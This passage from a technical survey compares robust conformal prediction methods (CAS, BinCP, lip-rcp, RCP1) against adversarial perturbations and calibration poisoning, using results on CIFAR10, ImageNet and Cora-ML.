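Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR10 with σ = 0.25, on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and on Cora-ML, a citation graph of scientific papers. They used networks trained on noisy data, 10,000 noisy copies per input and only 100 to 150 calibration examples. CAS gave smaller sets at every radius and coverage level. The difference grew with the radius and reached a factor of two or three, especially on ImageNet and Cora-ML.

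Those comparisons leave out the sampling correction because the original RSCP has none, so neither method's sets carry a strict guarantee. With the correction, on CIFAR10 at σ = 0.25, RSCP's sets grew to almost all ten labels at large radii, while those from CAS stayed small. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski measured an average of 2.18 labels for corrected CAS with the HPS score, at ε = 0.12 with 2,000 copies. As a rough comparison, Yan and colleagues had measured 2.11 for uncorrected RSCP at ε = 0.125 and all ten labels for RSCP+ without its transformation, but they used other networks and only 256 copies. CAS can therefore include the sampling correction with little or no increase in set size at this radius, but it needs thousands of copies to do so.

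### Binary features and graphs

For binary data, such as the features of a paper in Cora-ML, the noise flips bits, because Gaussian noise would make no sense. Each 0 becomes a 1 with probability p₀, and each 1 becomes a 0 with probability p₁. Most features are 0, so a small p₀ keeps the noisy copies sparse. On Cora-ML, Zargarbashi and colleagues used p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.6.

The bound for this noise is still easy to compute, although there is no formula for it like Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). The ratio of a noisy copy's probability around x̃ to its probability around x depends only on the bits that the attacker changed. If the attacker may add r_a ones and delete r_d, the copies fall into r_a + r_d + 1 groups, each with a constant ratio. The worst-case function takes the value 1 on the groups with the highest ratios, added in descending order until their total probability around x reaches the observed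 average.

Suppose the attacker changes a single bit from 0 to 1 and the average score around x is 0.5. That bit is 1 in only 1% of the noisy copies around x, but in 40% of those around x̃. The worst function is therefore 1 on every copy where the bit is 1, and these copies contribute 0.01 to the average around x. The other 99% contribute the remaining 0.49, so the function averages about 0.495 on them. Its average around x̃ is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.495, or about 0.70.

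In an earlier paper, Bojchevski and colleagues solved this problem only for the average. CAS extends their solution to the whole distribution by solving the problem separately at each level, which takes at most a few milliseconds.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski caution that in their graph experiments, the defender trains and calibrates on the complete clean graph, including the test nodes. Such a defender could be perfectly robust just by memorizing the graph. In a realistic setting, new nodes arrive after training and may already be perturbed. Since a graph network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, the attack could then also change the calibration scores. The experiments on Cora-ML compare the two methods' bounds, but they don't show that either method would protect a real graph.

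### When the attacker changes the calibration data

A poisoning attacker tries to lower the calibration scores, which lowers the threshold and excludes more true labels. Suppose the attacker may change at most k calibration inputs, each within the perturbation ball. The defender considers every clean calibration set that could have led to the one received and uses the highest threshold that any of them would give. The true clean set is among them, so this threshold is at least as high as the one from the clean data, and the ordinary coverage proof applies.

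Zargarbashi and colleagues write this search as a mixed-integer program. Each calibration score can take any value between its lower and upper bounds over the ball, but at most k scores may differ from their observed values. One binary variable per example marks whether its score has changed, and another marks whether the score lies below the threshold. A standard solver takes a few minutes. If labels rather than inputs may be wrong, the program instead chooses one label per example, with at most k changes, and needs no bounds on the scores.

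Counting can replace the solver. A threshold of t is possible exactly when at least n − b + 1 scores can be t or higher, where b is the usual rank. For each candidate t, one counts the observed scores that are already that high and adds up to k others whose upper bounds reach t. In the worked example with nine calibration examples and b = 8, two scores have to reach t. The ninth score is already 0.70, and with k = 1 the eighth can rise from 0.45 to 0.62, so the threshold becomes 0.62. By the same argument, k changes can never push the threshold past the score of rank b + k, so a defender who uses that rank is safe against any k corrupted examples, whatever the attacker did to them.

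On CIFAR10, protecting against a few changes made the prediction sets only slightly larger. With one wrong label, an attack lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 89.7% to 87.2%. The robust threshold raised it to 90.0%, and the average set grew from 1.41 to 1.58 labels. The next table gives set sizes for changed inputs at σ = 0.25.

| Radius ε | Inputs the attacker may change | Without sampling correction | With sampling correction |
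|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| 0.12 | all | 2.47 | 3.17 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.76 |
| 0.25 | all | 4.48 | 7.32 |

With three changed inputs, the sets are smaller at the larger radius. This must come from random variation between runs, since a larger radius can only raise the threshold for a given calibration set. If the attacker may change all inputs, every score can take its upper bound, and the threshold is the same as in calibration-time bounding.

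A defender can also protect against both poisoning and evasion by combining the raised threshold with lower bounds on the test scores, though each of these enlarges the prediction sets.

### BinCP: counting instead of averaging

CAS bounds many levels because it needs the average score. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski instead use a quantile of the noisy scores, which requires bounding only one level. For a fixed share p, such as 0.6, a label's new score is the smallest value τ such that at least 60% of the noisy copies of the input give the label a score of τ or less. This is an ordinary nonconformity score, so calibrating on it gives valid sets for clean data. The threshold is the value of rank b among the calibration quantiles, and a label enters the set if at least 60% of the noisy copies give it a score at or below this threshold.

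To make the sets robust, one has to know how far an attacker can lower that 60%. Whether a copy scores at or below the threshold is a yes-or-no question, so the RSCP bound limits how far the attacker can raise the share of "no" answers from 1 − p. Equivalently, the share of "yes" answers can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

For p = 0.6 and ε/σ = 0.5, this is 0.40. The robust set therefore contains every label for which at least 40% of the noisy copies of x̃ score at or below the threshold.

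This number applies to every image and label because it depends only on p and ε/σ. CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration example, or for each label of each test image. Test-time and calibration-time bounding also give identical sets here. Raising every test share by the shift and comparing it with 60% gives the same result as comparing the unchanged share with 40%, because the upward and downward shifts cancel. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that the shifts also cancel for bit flips and uniform noise.

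BinCP is closer to RSCP than to CAS. The paper also allows fixing the cutoff τ in advance and calibrating the share p instead, and BinCP is then exactly RSCP applied to a score that is 0 below the cutoff and 1 above it. The average of such a score determines its whole distribution, so a bound based on the average is as tight as one based on the distribution. The steep sigmoid in PTT, the transformation that made RSCP+ usable, approximates the same step function. Because BinCP only compares scores with a cutoff, it also works with unbounded scores such as logits, which RSCP and CAS can't use.

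### Why BinCP needs fewer samples

The number of "yes" answers among N noisy copies follows a binomial distribution, so one can use the exact Clopper–Pearson confidence interval instead of an inequality that holds for any distribution. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski lower the share p at calibration, compute the shift from the lowered value, and raise each label's measured share at test time. The failure probabilities of all n + K intervals sum to η, and as in CAS, calibration uses the coverage level 1 − α + η.

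The next table shows the effect of this correction for p = 0.6, 150 calibration images, ten labels and η = 0.002. The second column gives the share of noisy copies that must score at or below the threshold for a label to enter the set when ε/σ = 0.5. The third gives the value of ε/σ beyond which a label enters even if no copies score that low, so every set contains all ten labels.

| Noisy copies | Share a label needs | Largest usable ε/σ |
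|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 40% | no limit |
| 10,000 | 36% | 3.3 |
| 2,000 | 31% | 2.7 |
| 500 | 23% | 2.0 |
| 150 | 11% | 1.3 |

The measured results agree with these calculated limits. With 2,000 copies and the APS score at σ = 0.12, BinCP's sets averaged 2.5 labels at ε = 0.25 (ε/σ = 2.1) and contained all ten at ε = 0.37 (ε/σ = 3.1). At σ = 0.25, they averaged 3.7 labels at ε = 0.5 and contained all ten at ε = 0.75.

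In Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's experiments on CIFAR10, the prediction sets from CAS grew sharply below 2,000 noisy copies, while those from BinCP were still small at about 150. The difference in set size narrowed as the number of copies rose. On Cora-ML, additional copies shrank the CAS sets considerably but made almost no difference to the BinCP sets.

### Set sizes on CIFAR10 and ImageNet

The table shows average set sizes on CIFAR10 using the HPS score, 2,000 noisy copies per image and the sampling correction. The networks were trained and tested with the same σ. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski averaged over 100 random calibration sets, and they say that using 2,000 copies and 90% coverage favours CAS.

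| σ | ε | CAS, 90% | BinCP, 90% | CAS, 95% | BinCP, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.84 | 1.67 | 6.73 | 2.39 |
| 0.12 | 0.25 | 7.08 | 2.37 | 10 | 3.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.18 | 1.95 | 4.08 | 2.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 6.75 | 3.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.82 | 3.48 | 9.95 | 4.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 4.85 | 3.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 6.44 | 4.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 9.29 | 5.32 |

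BinCP's prediction sets are 9% to 15% smaller than those from CAS when ε/σ is at most 1 and the target coverage is 90%, except at σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, where they are 17% smaller. The difference is large when ε is large relative to σ or the target coverage is 95%. BinCP also works much better when the network was trained at a different noise level from the one used in testing. With a network trained at σ = 0.12 and tested at σ = 0.25, CAS returned all ten labels even at ε = 0.06, while BinCP returned 4.9.

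On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, CAS with 2,000 copies and the sampling correction gave trivial sets at 90% coverage. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore compared the methods at 85%, where BinCP's sets were smaller. Without the correction, the two methods gave similar sets, so BinCP's advantage on ImageNet comes almost entirely from needing a smaller correction rather than from a tighter bound on the attack.

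A likely reason that CAS fails on ImageNet at 90% coverage is that the true label gets a very low probability on more than a tenth of the noisy pictures. The 90% threshold is then already close to 1, and even a small margin pushes it past 1, whereas the 85% threshold leaves some room for the margin. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski suggest that CAS fails because its failure probability has to cover 1,000 labels, but this is probably not the main reason, since the margins grow only slowly with the number of labels.

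BinCP's advantage over RSCP+ is less clear. In Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's tests on CIFAR10, with σ = 0.25 and 2,000 copies, BinCP gave smaller sets than RSCP+ with PTT. They used about 380 labelled images, 200 of them for the transformation, because they consider Yan and colleagues' 5,250 unrealistic. But with 5,250, Yan and colleagues measured 1.87 labels per set at ε = 0.125 with 2,048 copies, slightly fewer than BinCP's 1.95 at ε = 0.12. The networks differ, so this doesn't show that RSCP+ is better, but BinCP's advantage may depend on labels being scarce. BinCP can also use the PTT score, which gave slightly smaller sets at larger radii than HPS did.

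### The cost that remains

Even with 150 noisy copies, the network must run 150 times for every prediction and every calibration image. Massena and colleagues point out that smoothing also multiplies the memory needed for a prediction by the number of copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski themselves list the 150 runs as a limitation of BinCP.

With even fewer noisy copies per input, the confidence intervals widen, so the prediction sets grow. For the ℓ1 norm, a special kind of uniform noise removes the need for these intervals because the defender can compute the shares exactly. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that this noise gave much smaller sets on CIFAR10 than Gaussian noise did at the same ℓ1 radius. For ℓ2 attacks, BinCP still has to estimate the shares from random samples. Zargarbashi and colleagues reported in 2025 that BinCP needs at least 70 to 110 copies per input to match the sets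 of a method that uses only one.

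## Networks built so that scores change slowly, 2025

CAS and BinCP need many network runs per image because they average or count scores over random noise. Massena and colleagues build the network so that its outputs change slowly as the image changes. Their method, lip-rcp, runs the network once per image, as ordinary conformal prediction does, and gets each bound from one multiplication. However, the defender has to train a network of this kind, which usually classifies clean images less accurately than an ordinary one.

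### One multiplication per bound

Suppose each logit z_y(x) has Lipschitz constant L_n, so that moving the input by a distance of ε changes the logit by at most L_n·ε. If the score changes by at most L_s times the change in the logit, then no score can move by more than L_n·L_s·ε within the ball. Because this bound is constant, the defender only has to add it to the threshold.

The score that Massena and colleagues use is

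s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((z_y(x) − b)/T),

where the user picks the temperature T and the offset b. The sigmoid is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is 1/4. Dividing its input by T multiplies that slope by 1/T, so L_s = 1/(4T). With L_n = 1, T = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, the shift is 0.03/0.4 = 0.075. If q = 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.575, so a label with a score of 0.55 enters the set and one with a score of 0.60 stays out.

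This shift uses the sigmoid's steepest slope everywhere, so it is much larger than necessary when the threshold is far from the midpoint. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.575 lowers the logit that a label needs by 0.0302, almost exactly ε. But if q = 0.9, raising the threshold to 0.975 lowers the required logit by 0.147, nearly five times ε. If q is 0.925 or more, the new threshold reaches 1 and every prediction set contains all labels.

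An appendix of the same paper gives a tighter bound that takes no extra computation. It adds L_n·ε to the logit before applying the sigmoid. Since the sigmoid always increases, the robust set is then

{y : z_y(x̃) ≥ τ − L_n·ε},

where τ is the logit at which the score equals q. T and b drop out entirely, so there is nothing to tune.

The sigmoid score depends on one logit, whereas the usual softmax score depends on all of them. A bound on the softmax has to allow for the logit of y rising by ε while every other logit falls by ε, which changes the difference between y's logit and each of the others by 2ε. This is probably why the sigmoid gave smaller sets in a test on CIFAR10 at ε = 0.03, averaging 1.72 labels compared with 2.38 for the softmax. In a test with another network and no robustness correction, the softmax gave slightly smaller sets, averaging 1.09 labels compared with 1.14.

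### Why an ordinary network doesn't allow this

Almost every network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The difficulty already appears in a network whose output is the sum of its ReLU neurons. At any input, the gradient of this output is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs at some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of them. For the vectors (3, 0) and (−1, 2), the constant is 3, the length of the first vector alone, because the sum of both has length 2.83. Each additional neuron doubles the number of subsets.

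Froese and colleagues report that for networks with two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) rules out efficient approximation even within factors that grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

A sound upper bound is easy to get, however. The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of these values over all layers is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux compared this product with the true constant on small networks with two inputs, where a fine grid search comes close to the true value. They also tested their own bound, SeqLip,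 which accounts for how the neurons between two consecutive layers can switch on and off.

| Linear layers | Product of layer constants | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17 |

The product is too large because it is calculated as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the one the next layer stretches most. In a trained network these directions rarely line up, and the resulting overestimates multiply across layers. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product was 36 million and SeqLip's estimate was about 5.5 million. Even with SeqLip's estimate and ε = 0.02, the defender would have to allow each logit to change by about 109,000, so every set would be trivial.

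Convex programming can give tighter bounds. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports bounds that almost match the true constant on networks for handwritten digits. But even the exact constant is the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so it can be far too high for most images. lip-rcp therefore needs networks whose constant is both known and small.

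### Building and training 1-Lipschitz networks

The standard approach is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, so that the product of the layer constants is also 1. Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value achieves this, but it leaves the other singular values below 1. Most changes to the input then shrink at every layer, and after many layers the logits barely respond to them. The bound of 1 is still sound but very loose.

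Orthogonal layers avoid much of this loss. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix equal 1, so the layer preserves lengths exactly. This also keeps gradients from vanishing during training. The other parts of the network need similar care:

- ReLU erases negative values, so the ImageNet network that Massena and colleagues built uses GroupSort2 instead, which sorts its inputs in pairs. The pair (−1, 2) becomes (2, −1), with the same length.
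- A residual block adds its input x to some function g(x), which could double the constant. A weighted average such as a·x + (1 − a)·g(x), with a between 0 and 1, keeps it at 1.
- The last layer makes each logit separately 1-Lipschitz.

Software recomputes the constrained weights at each training step. In a small test, this added about 20% to training time with batches of 1,024 images and 10% with batches of 2,048. After training, one can save the result as ordinary weights, so predictions take no longer than with an unconstrained network of the same shape.

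The constraint limits how confident the network can be. If two images are 3 units apart, a 1-Lipschitz logit can differ by at most 3 between them, but an ordinary training loss still rewards larger differences. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training such networks, notes that the rigid constraint often prevents the large margins that certification needs, and that dividing the logits by a temperature in the loss is the same as rescaling the Lipschitz constant. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this temperature to set how much accuracy to give up for robustness. Massena and colleagues use a different loss, which rewards a fixed margin of 0.6 on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 and 0.3 on TinyImageNet.

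*LipNeXt* (2026) lists the accuracy of several earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, three of which appear below. The last three columns give certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the Lipschitz bound proves that no ℓ2 attack of the given radius can change the predicted class.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.14 | ε = 0.28 | ε = 0.42 |
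|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR100 | SLL X-Large | 236 million | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

The ordinary networks of Gendler and colleagues classified 89.9% of CIFAR10 images and 71.0% of CIFAR100 images correctly, so the constraint lowers accuracy by around 20 percentage points. Smoothing lowers it by a similar amount, since their CIFAR10 network trained on noise with σ = 0.25 reached 75.2%. The networks in *LipNeXt*, which scale to billions of parameters, beat the earlier ones on nearly every measure. But with extra training data, making them larger raised clean accuracy while lowering certified accuracy.

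### Results on small images

Massena and colleagues followed the test of Jeary and colleagues on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, with the same numbers of calibration and test images and a 90% coverage target. Over 25 random splits, lip-rcp gave smaller sets than CAS, VRCP and the other robust methods on all three datasets, and its coverage was closer to 90%. On CIFAR10, its sets averaged 1.72 labels with 94.9% coverage. VRCP-I had averaged 4.45 labels with 98.6% coverage at the same radius. Jeary and colleagues also measured an average of 1.72 labels for ordinary conformal prediction on their own network.

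Much of this advantage probably comes from the networks. VRCP needs small networks, and Jeary and colleagues trained theirs without regard to robustness. For lip-rcp, both the architecture and the loss favour slowly changing outputs. The result shows that training a network for certification works better than verifying an ordinary one afterwards, but it doesn't show how well a verifier would do on a network trained for verification.

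The smoothing methods had a different handicap. Massena and colleagues set σ = 2ε in all their smoothing tests, citing Yan and colleagues, who had worked at the larger radius of 0.125. This rule gives too little noise at small radii, as in the test by Jeary and colleagues. Most of the networks used for CAS also had no training on noisy images. The exception, a CIFAR10 network, still returned all ten labels, but it was tested with only 64 noisy copies per image, far fewer than CAS needs.

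One further test used the same network for every method, a 1-Lipschitz network with 10.7 million parameters, on CIFAR10 at ε = 0.03.

| Method | Coverage | Set size | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| lip-rcp | 92.8% | 1.89 | 10 s |
| CAS, 1,024 copies | 94.6% | 2.30 | 2,615 s |
| VRCP with CROWN | – | – | out of memory |

Here CAS came much closer, even though σ was again 2ε and the network was designed for its competitor. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune σ and that tuning could improve the result. The difference in running time is much more convincing, because changing σ does not reduce the number of network runs.

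The Lipschitz bound also helps when an attacker changes some of the calibration images, because it limits how much each score can change. With 4,750 calibration images and a network that was 72.6% accurate on CIFAR10, protecting against 50 images changed by up to 0.25 raised the average set size from 2.07 to 2.19. Protecting against six changed images made almost no difference. Small increases are expected from the counting argument for poisoning, since moving up 50 ranks among 4,750 raises the target coverage by only about one percentage point.

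### ImageNet

Massena and colleagues could not run VRCP on ImageNet, so they compared lip-rcp only with CAS, at ε = 0.02 and a 90% target.

| Method | Images | Coverage | Set size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lip-rcp | 50,000 | 97.4% | 111 | 0.012 s |
| CAS, 1,024 copies | 500 | 100% | 1,000 | 7.92 s |

Calibration used 40% of the images, which is 20,000 for lip-rcp and 200 for CAS. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because lip-rcp still averaged 118.5 labels in one run with 500 images.

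The network and the noise matter more. CAS ran on a ResNet50 that was not trained with noise, and the σ = 2ε rule gave the noise a standard deviation of 0.04. More noise alone would probably not have helped, since CAS also returned trivial sets at σ = 0.5 in Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's tests. The comparison therefore confirms that CAS fails on ImageNet with about a thousand copies, but it provides little evidence about other smoothing methods.

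An average of 111 labels is also large for such a small radius. An ℓ2 change of 0.02 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture alters each value by about 1/75 of a brightness step. Yet allowing for it raised coverage from the 90% target to 97.4%, so about 7% of the true labels must have had logits just below the ordinary threshold. Many wrong labels probably lie in the same narrow band, because a 1-Lipschitz network has to fit a thousand classes into a small range of logits.

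### Auditing ordinary prediction sets

The audit of ordinary prediction sets by Massena and colleagues, which the section on verifiers introduced, limits coverage under attack from above as well as from below:

P[s_max(x, y) ≤ q] ≤ coverage under attack ≤ P[s_min(x, y) ≤ q].

The defender estimates both probabilities from m new labelled examples and widens the range with exact binomial confidence limits. The lower end is the useful one for safety. The upper end also allows for changes that help the classifier, so it is never below the clean coverage.

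These limits hold for all radii at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m examples. Checking m − 1 radii for each end is enough to cover them all. The lower probability can only fall as ε grows, so one can pick the radii at which it crosses 1/m, 2/m and so on, and it changes by at most 1/m between neighbouring radii. Each confidence limit therefore gets a failure probability of δ/(2m − 2), and the final bounds are 1/m wider. The theorem in the main text omits this 1/m, although the proofs in the appendix include it. With 5,000 examples, it is 0.02 percentage points.

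Making the guarantee hold at every radius lowers the certified coverage only slightly. Suppose m = 5,000, δ = 0.0001, and 80% of the examples have s_max ≤ q at some radius. The certified coverage at that radius is just under 78% if the guarantee has to hold only there, and just under 77% if it has to hold at every radius at once.

The audit takes very little computation when the network has a known Lipschitz constant. If an example has a score of s and the constant is L_n·L_s, the score's upper bound stays at or below q for every radius up to (q − s)/(L_n·L_s). One network run per example gives the whole curve of coverage against radius, whereas a verifier must be rerun at each radius. On CIFAR10, certified coverage was higher with a 1-Lipschitz network than with CROWN on a network suited to verification. Massena and colleagues also ran the audit on ImageNet with 35,000 examples.

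Without new examples, a coverage claim can be false, as in the theorem of Gendler and colleagues. They claimed that undefended prediction sets have coverage of at least τ under attack, and they computed τ from the calibration scores. The coverage in their theorem is an average over all calibration draws, so it is fixed, while τ changes from draw to draw. If the true coverage is 80%, one calibration set might give τ = 78% and another 82%, and the claim is false for the second set. Massena and colleagues point out that the proof relied on a lemma that holds only for a level fixed in advance. The 2024 CAS paper repeated the mistake, but it doesn't affect the robust prediction sets in either paper. Tests would rarely reveal the mistake, because loose score bounds push τ well below the true coverage.

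### Which approach gives smaller sets?

Massena and colleagues claim that lip-rcp outperforms the state of the art in both set size and speed. They argue that smoothing methods must correct for sampling error in both the scores and the coverage level, and need an unrealistic number of samples. In the same year, Zargarbashi and colleagues wrote that smoothing gives smaller sets than deterministic methods. They proposed a smoothing method that needs only one noisy copy of each input, so it no longer requires more network runs than deterministic methods.

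As evidence, Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the single-sample method on CIFAR10 at small radii with the published results for VRCP and lip-rcp, and it gave smaller sets. But the networks were very different. Zargarbashi and colleagues first removed the noise with a 50-million-parameter diffusion model, then classified the image with a vision transformer that others had pretrained on ImageNet. This transformer is 97.9% accurate on clean CIFAR10 images, so a single label is nearly always enough. A 1-Lipschitz network with about 73% accuracy needs larger sets even without an attack.

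The comparison still matters to someone choosing a method, because smoothing works with any pretrained model. Lip-rcp can't use an ordinary transformer, for example, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. But the comparison is as uneven a test of the bounds themselves as the tests that favour lip-rcp.

The next table collects results from several papers, all for ℓ2 attacks and a 90% coverage target. The smoothing results either include a correction for sampling or come from the single-sample method, which needs none.

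| Dataset | Method | Network | ε | Runs per image | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | lip-rcp | 1-Lipschitz, 25 million parameters | 0.03 | 1 | 1.72 |
| CIFAR10 | Single-sample | ResNet trained on noise, σ = 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 | 2.16 |
| CIFAR10 | BinCP | ResNet trained on noise, σ = 0.12 | 0.12 | 2,000 | 1.67 |
| ImageNet | lip-rcp | 1-Lipschitz | 0.02 | 1 | 111 |
| ImageNet | Single-sample | ResNet trained on noise, σ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 1 | 14.0 |
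| ImageNet | RSCP+ with PTT | ResNet trained on noise, σ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1,024 | 10.3 |

On CIFAR10, neither method is clearly better. BinCP produced slightly smaller sets than lip-rcp at four times the radius, but needed 2,000 times as many network runs. When each method used one run and no large pretrained model, lip-rcp produced the smaller sets, but at half the radius.

On ImageNet, the published results clearly favour smoothing. The single-sample method's prediction sets averaged an eighth as many labels as lip-rcp's at three times the radius, also with one run per image. RSCP+ with PTT had even smaller sets at more than twelve times the radius. Differences between the networks can explain lip-rcp's larger sets, since a more accurate 1-Lipschitz network would need fewer labels. The difference in radius can't, because it favoured lip-rcp.

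Zargarbashi and colleagues also criticize the tests of VRCP and lip-rcp for using small radii, about a tenth of those common in smoothing papers. Massena and colleagues leave larger radii to future work. The certified accuracies above suggest that 1-Lipschitz networks can handle larger radii, at least on CIFAR10, where AOL Large still certified 49% of images at ε = 0.42. The norm limits lip-rcp more firmly than the radius does, because the layers control ℓ2 distances. To protect against ℓ∞ attacks, lip-rcp has to cover the much larger ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ ball, as does smoothing with Gaussian noise.

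A fair test should let each method train its own network, because each works best on a network trained for it, but should fix the training data (including any pretraining), the number of parameters and the computing time per prediction. Both methods would use the same calibration images, target coverage and radii, perhaps from 0.02 to 0.5, and tune σ or the training margin on separate data. Reporting clean accuracy and the sizes of both the ordinary and the robust prediction sets would show how many of the extra labels come from the bounds and how many from a weaker classifier.

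## Guarantees that do not bound each score, 2023 to 2026

The methods so far compute a bound for each input, either on its score or on the share of its noisy copies that score below a cutoff. RCP1, the single-sample method from the last comparison, instead bounds the probability that the whole procedure covers the true label. It still protects against every perturbation in the ball, provided the attacker can't predict the noise. Other methods don't need a bound for each input because they guarantee less, for example by protecting against only random perturbations or only the attacks on a list.

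### How RCP1 works

Zargarbashi and colleagues change ordinary conformal prediction in two places. They add noise once to every input, and they calibrate at a stricter level than the user asked for. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it goes like this:

1. For each calibration example, draw noise δᵢ and compute sᵢ = s(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).
2. Set the nominal level 1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + ε/σ).
3. Let q be the score of rank ⌈(n+1)(1 − α′)⌉.
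4. For the received input x̃, draw new noise δ and return {y : s(x̃ + δ, y) ≤ q}.

(The printed pseudocode passes α to the quantile function in step 3, but the accompanying text asks for α′.)

For 90% coverage, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If ε/σ = 0.5, the sum in step 2 is 1.78 and the nominal level is 96.3%. If ε/σ = 1, the nominal level is 98.9%. The method estimates no average, so it needs no correction for sampling error. It works with any score, bounded or not, and for regression.

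### Why the stricter level is enough

Adding independent noise to exchangeable inputs leaves them exchangeable, so on a clean test input x, the noisy score of the true label is at most q with probability at least 1 − α′.

The calibration data and their noise determine q. With these and the clean test example (x, y) held fixed, only the last noise draw, δ, is random. Let p be the probability over this draw that s(x + δ, y) ≤ q. This p varies between test examples, but its average is at least 1 − α′.

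Whether the noisy score is at most q is a yes-or-no question about the noisy input, so the smoothing bound behind RSCP and BinCP applies to p. An attacker who moves x by up to ε can't push p below

g(p) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

Coverage under attack is therefore at least the average of g(p). But conformal prediction guarantees only the average of p, not its value for any one example, so the proof has to relate the average of g(p) to g of the average. This is where it uses convexity. The slope of g increases with p, so g is convex, and by Jensen's inequality the average of g(p) is at least g of the average. Since g also increases with p,

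coverage under attack ≥ average of g(p) ≥ g(average of p) ≥ g(1 − α′) = 1 − α.

Suppose the clean coverage is 90% and ε/σ = 0.5. If p is 0.9 for every example, an attacker can lower coverage to 78.3%. If instead p is 1 for nine tenths of the examples and 0 for the rest, the attacker can't lower it at all, because g(1) = 1. Since g is convex, the first case is the worst. If g were concave, uneven values of p would let the attacker lower coverage further, and the average of p would not be enough to bound it.

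Zargarbashi and colleagues also prove convexity for other kinds of noise. They call the guarantee very conservative because it uses no information about how the scores are distributed. On real images, p is probably often close to 0 or 1, where the attacker can change it least.

### Set sizes and running times

The next table shows results on ImageNet with a ResNet trained on noisy images, σ = 0.5 and a 90% target. The third column gives the smallest calibration set for which the rank in step 3 exists.

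| ε | Nominal level | Calibration examples needed | Coverage, clean images | Set size | Sets with at most 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 12 | 92.1% | 14.0 | 62.6% |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 26 | 96.4% | 34.0 | 43.2% |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 88 | 98.9% | 98.5 | 25.2% |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 369 | 99.8% | 275 | 11.5% |
| 1.00 | 99.95% | about 1,940 | 100% | 1,000 | 0% |

The size of the calibration set can affect performance, although Zargarbashi and colleagues write that it ultimately doesn't. On CIFAR10, they calibrated on about 205 images. At ε/σ = 1.5, where the method needs 369, every prediction set contained all ten labels.

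On ImageNet, RCP1's sets were about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 noisy copies per image. On CIFAR10 with σ = 0.25, BinCP needed 150 to 200 copies to match RCP1 at a radius of ε = 0.06, but only 60 to 70 at ε = 0.25. At the larger radius, BinCP with 200 copies averaged about 2.9 labels per set, compared with 4.2 for RCP1. Zargarbashi and colleagues don't claim that RCP1 beats BinCP when computation is unlimited.

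RCP1 saves a lot of time when the network is large. The larger ImageNet pipeline, which again combines a diffusion model with a transformer, has 857 million parameters. On an H100 graphics card, RCP1 processes 5,000 images with this pipeline in under three minutes, while BinCP with 128 copies takes almost six hours.

They also suggest spending the saved time on a larger model, and say that RCP1 with the large pipeline takes considerably less time than BinCP with the ResNet. By their own timings, the two options take about the same time. One run of the large pipeline takes about 33 milliseconds and one run of the ResNet about 0.2, so a single large run takes as long as 160 small ones.

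The same argument works for conformal risk control, where the user limits an expected loss instead of the probability of missing the label. In a test on street scenes, the method marked pixels that might show a car and was allowed to miss 15% of car pixels on average. Protection at ε = 0.06 with σ = 0.25 required calibrating to a limit of 10.1% instead. The marked area grew from 8.3% to 11.0% of the image, while cars filled 5.4%. The test was a single run with 100 calibration images.

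### What RCP1 gives up

RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over the noise. For a given draw of the noise, the perturbation ball may contain points whose prediction set excludes the true label.

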